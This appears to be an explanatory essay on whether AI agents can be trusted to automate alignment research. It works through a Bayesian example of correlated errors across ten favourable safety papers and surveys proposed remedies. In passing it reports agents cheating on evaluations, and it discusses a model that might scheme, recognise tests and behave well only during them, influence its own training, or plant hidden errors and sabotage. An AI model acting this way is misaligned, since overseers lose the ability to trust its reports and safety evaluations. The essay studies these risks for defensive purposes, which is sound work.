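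Shared weights, training data and training methods could make agents' papers more correlated than human ones. Error correlations measured on quizzes and forecasts make this plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure it for research. They also expect agents to produce more papers than people can read carefully. Hurried reviewers miss more, and a larger body of evidence contains more hidden connections.

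The remaining reason is that the case for a superhuman model's safety might depend on arguments that people cannot follow. This has not happened yet in Anthropic's experiments. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with the methods themselves. But they expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if training rewards only results, and they suggest also training agents to explain themselves clearly.

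Bowkis and colleagues identify the agents, the human reviewers and the research process as sources of correlated uncertainty. Anthropic's August study could have had all three sources. The research agents and the monitors that approved their code ran on the same model, one small team judged the results, and every method for a given failure was tested on the same benchmarks. Using models from several companies would make the agents less alike, but the reviewers and the benchmarks would stay the same.

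### Ten favourable papers

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. They give no numbers, but suppose each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is not. Each favourable paper then multiplies the odds of safety by $0.9/0.3 = 3$. Starting from even odds, ten independent favourable papers would bring the odds to $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1, which leaves a risk of about 0.002%.

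Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is faulty, and that with a faulty theory each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is safe. If the model is safe, the probability of ten favourable papers is still $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.349. If it is unsafe, the probability is

$$0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.0349.$$

Almost all of this comes from the second term, in which the theory is faulty. The risk that the model is unsafe, given ten favourable papers, is therefore

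$$\frac{0.0349}{0.0349 + 0.349} \approx 9.1\%.$$

This is more than 5,000 times the risk for independent papers. The table shows what happens as favourable papers accumulate.

| Favourable papers | Risk if papers are independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

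If $q$ is the probability of a shared fault, the risk can't fall below $q/(1+q)$, no matter how many papers of this kind the agents write. When $q$ is 1%, the risk is still about 1% after ten papers.

A sceptical reader might try to deal with this by trusting each AI-written paper less, for example by letting each favourable paper multiply the odds of safety by 1.2 instead of 3. The estimated risk is then 14% after ten papers, but about one in 80 million after a hundred, which agents can easily write. The reader has to limit how much the whole body of work can count, because enough papers can outweigh a discount on each one.

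Evidence of a different kind helps much more. If five of the ten papers rely on another theory, with an independent 10% chance of being faulty, the risk falls from 9.1% to 1.1%. Alternatively, researchers could test the original theory directly. Suppose a sound theory always passes the test and a faulty one passes 20% of the time. A pass lowers the chance that the theory is faulty from 10% to 2.2%, and the risk falls to 2.1%.

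The 10% is hard to know because the researchers may not have noticed that they are making an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do, and that the dependence can change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, for example, every paper that treated this as impossible fails at once. Banks had a similar problem in 2008, when models of mortgage risk based on years of rising house prices failed together.

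### Starting with problems that software can score

Anthropic's researchers propose automating the easier part of alignment research first. Responding to Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argue that their task is comparatively safe to automate because methods are judged on benchmarks fixed in advance. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers can't spend the time they give to well-specified problems on the vaguer ones that most need human judgement. If agents take over the well-specified problems, people can concentrate on designing evaluations, which Wen and colleagues now consider the main bottleneck. They also hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help people supervise research that nobody can score.

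This order is sensible, but somebody still has to decide what a high score means. Anthropic's own results show how hard it is to design a good evaluation. Wen and colleagues did not predict the ways their agents would cheat, and in August the later gains on two leaderboards brought little or no improvement in a separate audit. A flaw in an evaluation affects every method that agents optimise against it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design the evaluations themselves one day, which could make such flaws harder for people to spot.

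Chen and colleagues grant that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also point out that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no benchmark, for example because it is new or was too rare in earlier models to attract attention. Their suggestions include training a model to forecast which failures the next generation will show, using earlier generations as practice, and building software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Both could save a lot of time. However, the forecaster would learn only from failures that people had noticed, so it might not predict a kind that every earlier evaluation had missed.

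### Carlsmith's case for cautious optimism

Carlsmith anticipated much of Bowkis and colleagues' argument a year earlier. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some projects try to improve one number, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. In normal science, such as biology or physics, the questions are vaguer, but researchers can answer many of them with experiments and mathematics. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, allows little of either, so people mostly have to evaluate it by thinking and arguing about it.

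Carlsmith sees much alignment research as normal science, with the advantages that experiments run at computer speed and researchers can look inside the model. He is fairly optimistic about automating this part because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He is more worried about conceptual research, where disagreements among experts last a long time.

An overall safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence. Carlsmith notes that this is also true of safety cases for nuclear power and aircraft. Engineers manage to make these judgements, which is somewhat encouraging, but they can draw on long operating records, including accidents, and no such records exist for a new kind of model.

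Carlsmith also argues that good indirect evidence can support a prediction about a situation nobody has observed, so proxies can sometimes replace the real test. For example, he can be confident that someone he knows well won't stab him with a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed that person one. The analogy is weaker for a capable AI, which might recognise the tests and behave well only during them. Carlsmith treats this as a crucial problem. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, but the model they are assessing might be.

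He proposes automating empirical research first and using large amounts of it to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. Some of this work would study the process that produces an answer as well as the answer itself. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but only if the suspect seems unable to invent such a story. Similarly, researchers could test whether an AI that learned from easy physics problems also does well on harder ones that they can mark. Success would give them some reason to trust it on problems they can't mark.

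The two arguments differ mainly on whether this trust is justified. Bowkis and colleagues reply that researchers can't confirm that good performance carries over to the hardest tasks unless they can evaluate those tasks or have a reliable theory of how models generalise. In the April study, one of the best methods worked on chat and mathematics but made results on code worse, which is a small warning. Carlsmith would presumably answer that many more experiments of this kind would show when performance carries over. That could work well when difficulty changes gradually, but less well if a more capable model behaves in a new way.

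Carlsmith also expects companies to work hard on evaluation because they want to automate many other jobs with unclear criteria. But solutions could come too late, and mistakes outside safety work usually do less harm. A company can repeat a failed training run, but a flawed safety case might cause irreversible harm. Carlsmith does not explain how to combine pieces of evidence that share an assumption, which is the problem in the ten-paper example.

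### Do human researchers have the same problem?

Human alignment researchers read many of the same papers, use the same benchmarks and often work for the same few organisations. The calculation would be the same if the ten favourable papers had human authors who all accepted the faulty theory. If human authors are less alike, so that the chance of a shared fault is 5% instead of 10%, the risk falls from 9.1% to 4.8%. That reduction is worthwhile, but both figures are thousands of times higher than the 0.002% for independent papers. Wrongly assuming independence therefore changes the estimate far more than replacing agents with human authors does.

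The measurements described earlier also suggest that the difference between people and models is one of degree. In Kohli's test, which favoured people, human panels shared fewer errors than panels of models, but in another study people labelling images also made many of the same mistakes. Neither study measured errors in research papers, so neither gives a reliable figure for how much more correlated errors are in automated research than in human research.

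Human fields may have an advantage because some researchers reject the dominant theory and can build a career by showing that it is wrong. Carlsmith reasonably sees lasting disagreement about alignment research as a sign that the research is hard to evaluate, but disagreement also exposes hidden assumptions. Agents with similar training may disagree less.

Automated research has advantages too. Agents can record every failed attempt, and researchers can rerun a whole project from a different starting assumption to see whether the conclusion changes. They can also give copies of an agent hundreds of problems with known answers and measure how often the copies make the same mistake. Doing this with human scientists would be slow and expensive.

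### Remedies

Bowkis and colleagues report no experiments of their own, so their remedies are proposals. Other researchers have tried parts of some of them.

One approach is to model the dependence between pieces of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggested in 2020 that safety cases should use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show which uncertain claims affect which others. In the ten-paper example, one point in the diagram would represent whether the model is safe and another whether the theory is sound. Arrows would run from both points to every paper, and the calculation above would follow from the diagram. UK AISI, the institute where Bowkis and colleagues work, similarly proposes sketching safety cases to show how claims, arguments and evidence are related.

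Critics can attack specific parts of a diagram, but a diagram can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well agents handle dependence by having them forecast sets of related events. For example, an agent could estimate the chance that floods will close all of ten roads along the same river. If it multiplies the ten roads' separate probabilities, its answer will be far too low.

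Another proposal is to condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. One agent would write the studies, and a second would read only those and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score. Condensing might add little risk. In the table above, reducing ten papers to three raises the risk only from 9.1% to 11.8%, and the reviewers can spend the time they save on testing the theory. But the score rewards agreement with the original papers, so a perfect summary of ten papers with a shared fault would reproduce the fault.

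Methods such as debate try to make a hard judgement easier by splitting it into smaller questions. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of these questions still need difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one. They also argue that existing methods have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are related.

Researchers can test these methods on completed projects whose results are too recent for a model to have learned. Carlsmith suggests keeping new string theory results out of the training data and checking whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with an AI's help. The rediscovery tests of Station and Co-Scientist resemble part of this proposal. They checked whether agents could find the answer, but not whether people without the right expertise could tell a good answer from a bad one. Because someone has already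 finished them, completed projects are also likely to be easier than the questions in a safety assessment.

The last proposal is an exercise in which one team instructs an agent to hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Related work covers narrower problems. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study by Marks and others on whether auditing techniques could detect hidden objectives in language models, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Gan and others for finding and repairing sabotage in machine learning code. In the 936-agent study, referees who read only the text objected to corrected drafts almost as often as to flawed ones. An exercise therefore needs sound papers as well as flawed ones, or a team that objects to everything will appear to do well.

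Planted errors can also help to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors (80%) and 20 genuine ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 25 genuine errors and five remain. But the genuine errors that matter most here are probably harder to find. If the people planting errors share the authors' faulty theory, they won't recognize it as a mistake they could plant, and the estimate will leave it out. Old papers that experts accepted and later experiments refuted would make a harder test, because real reviewers have already missed their errors.
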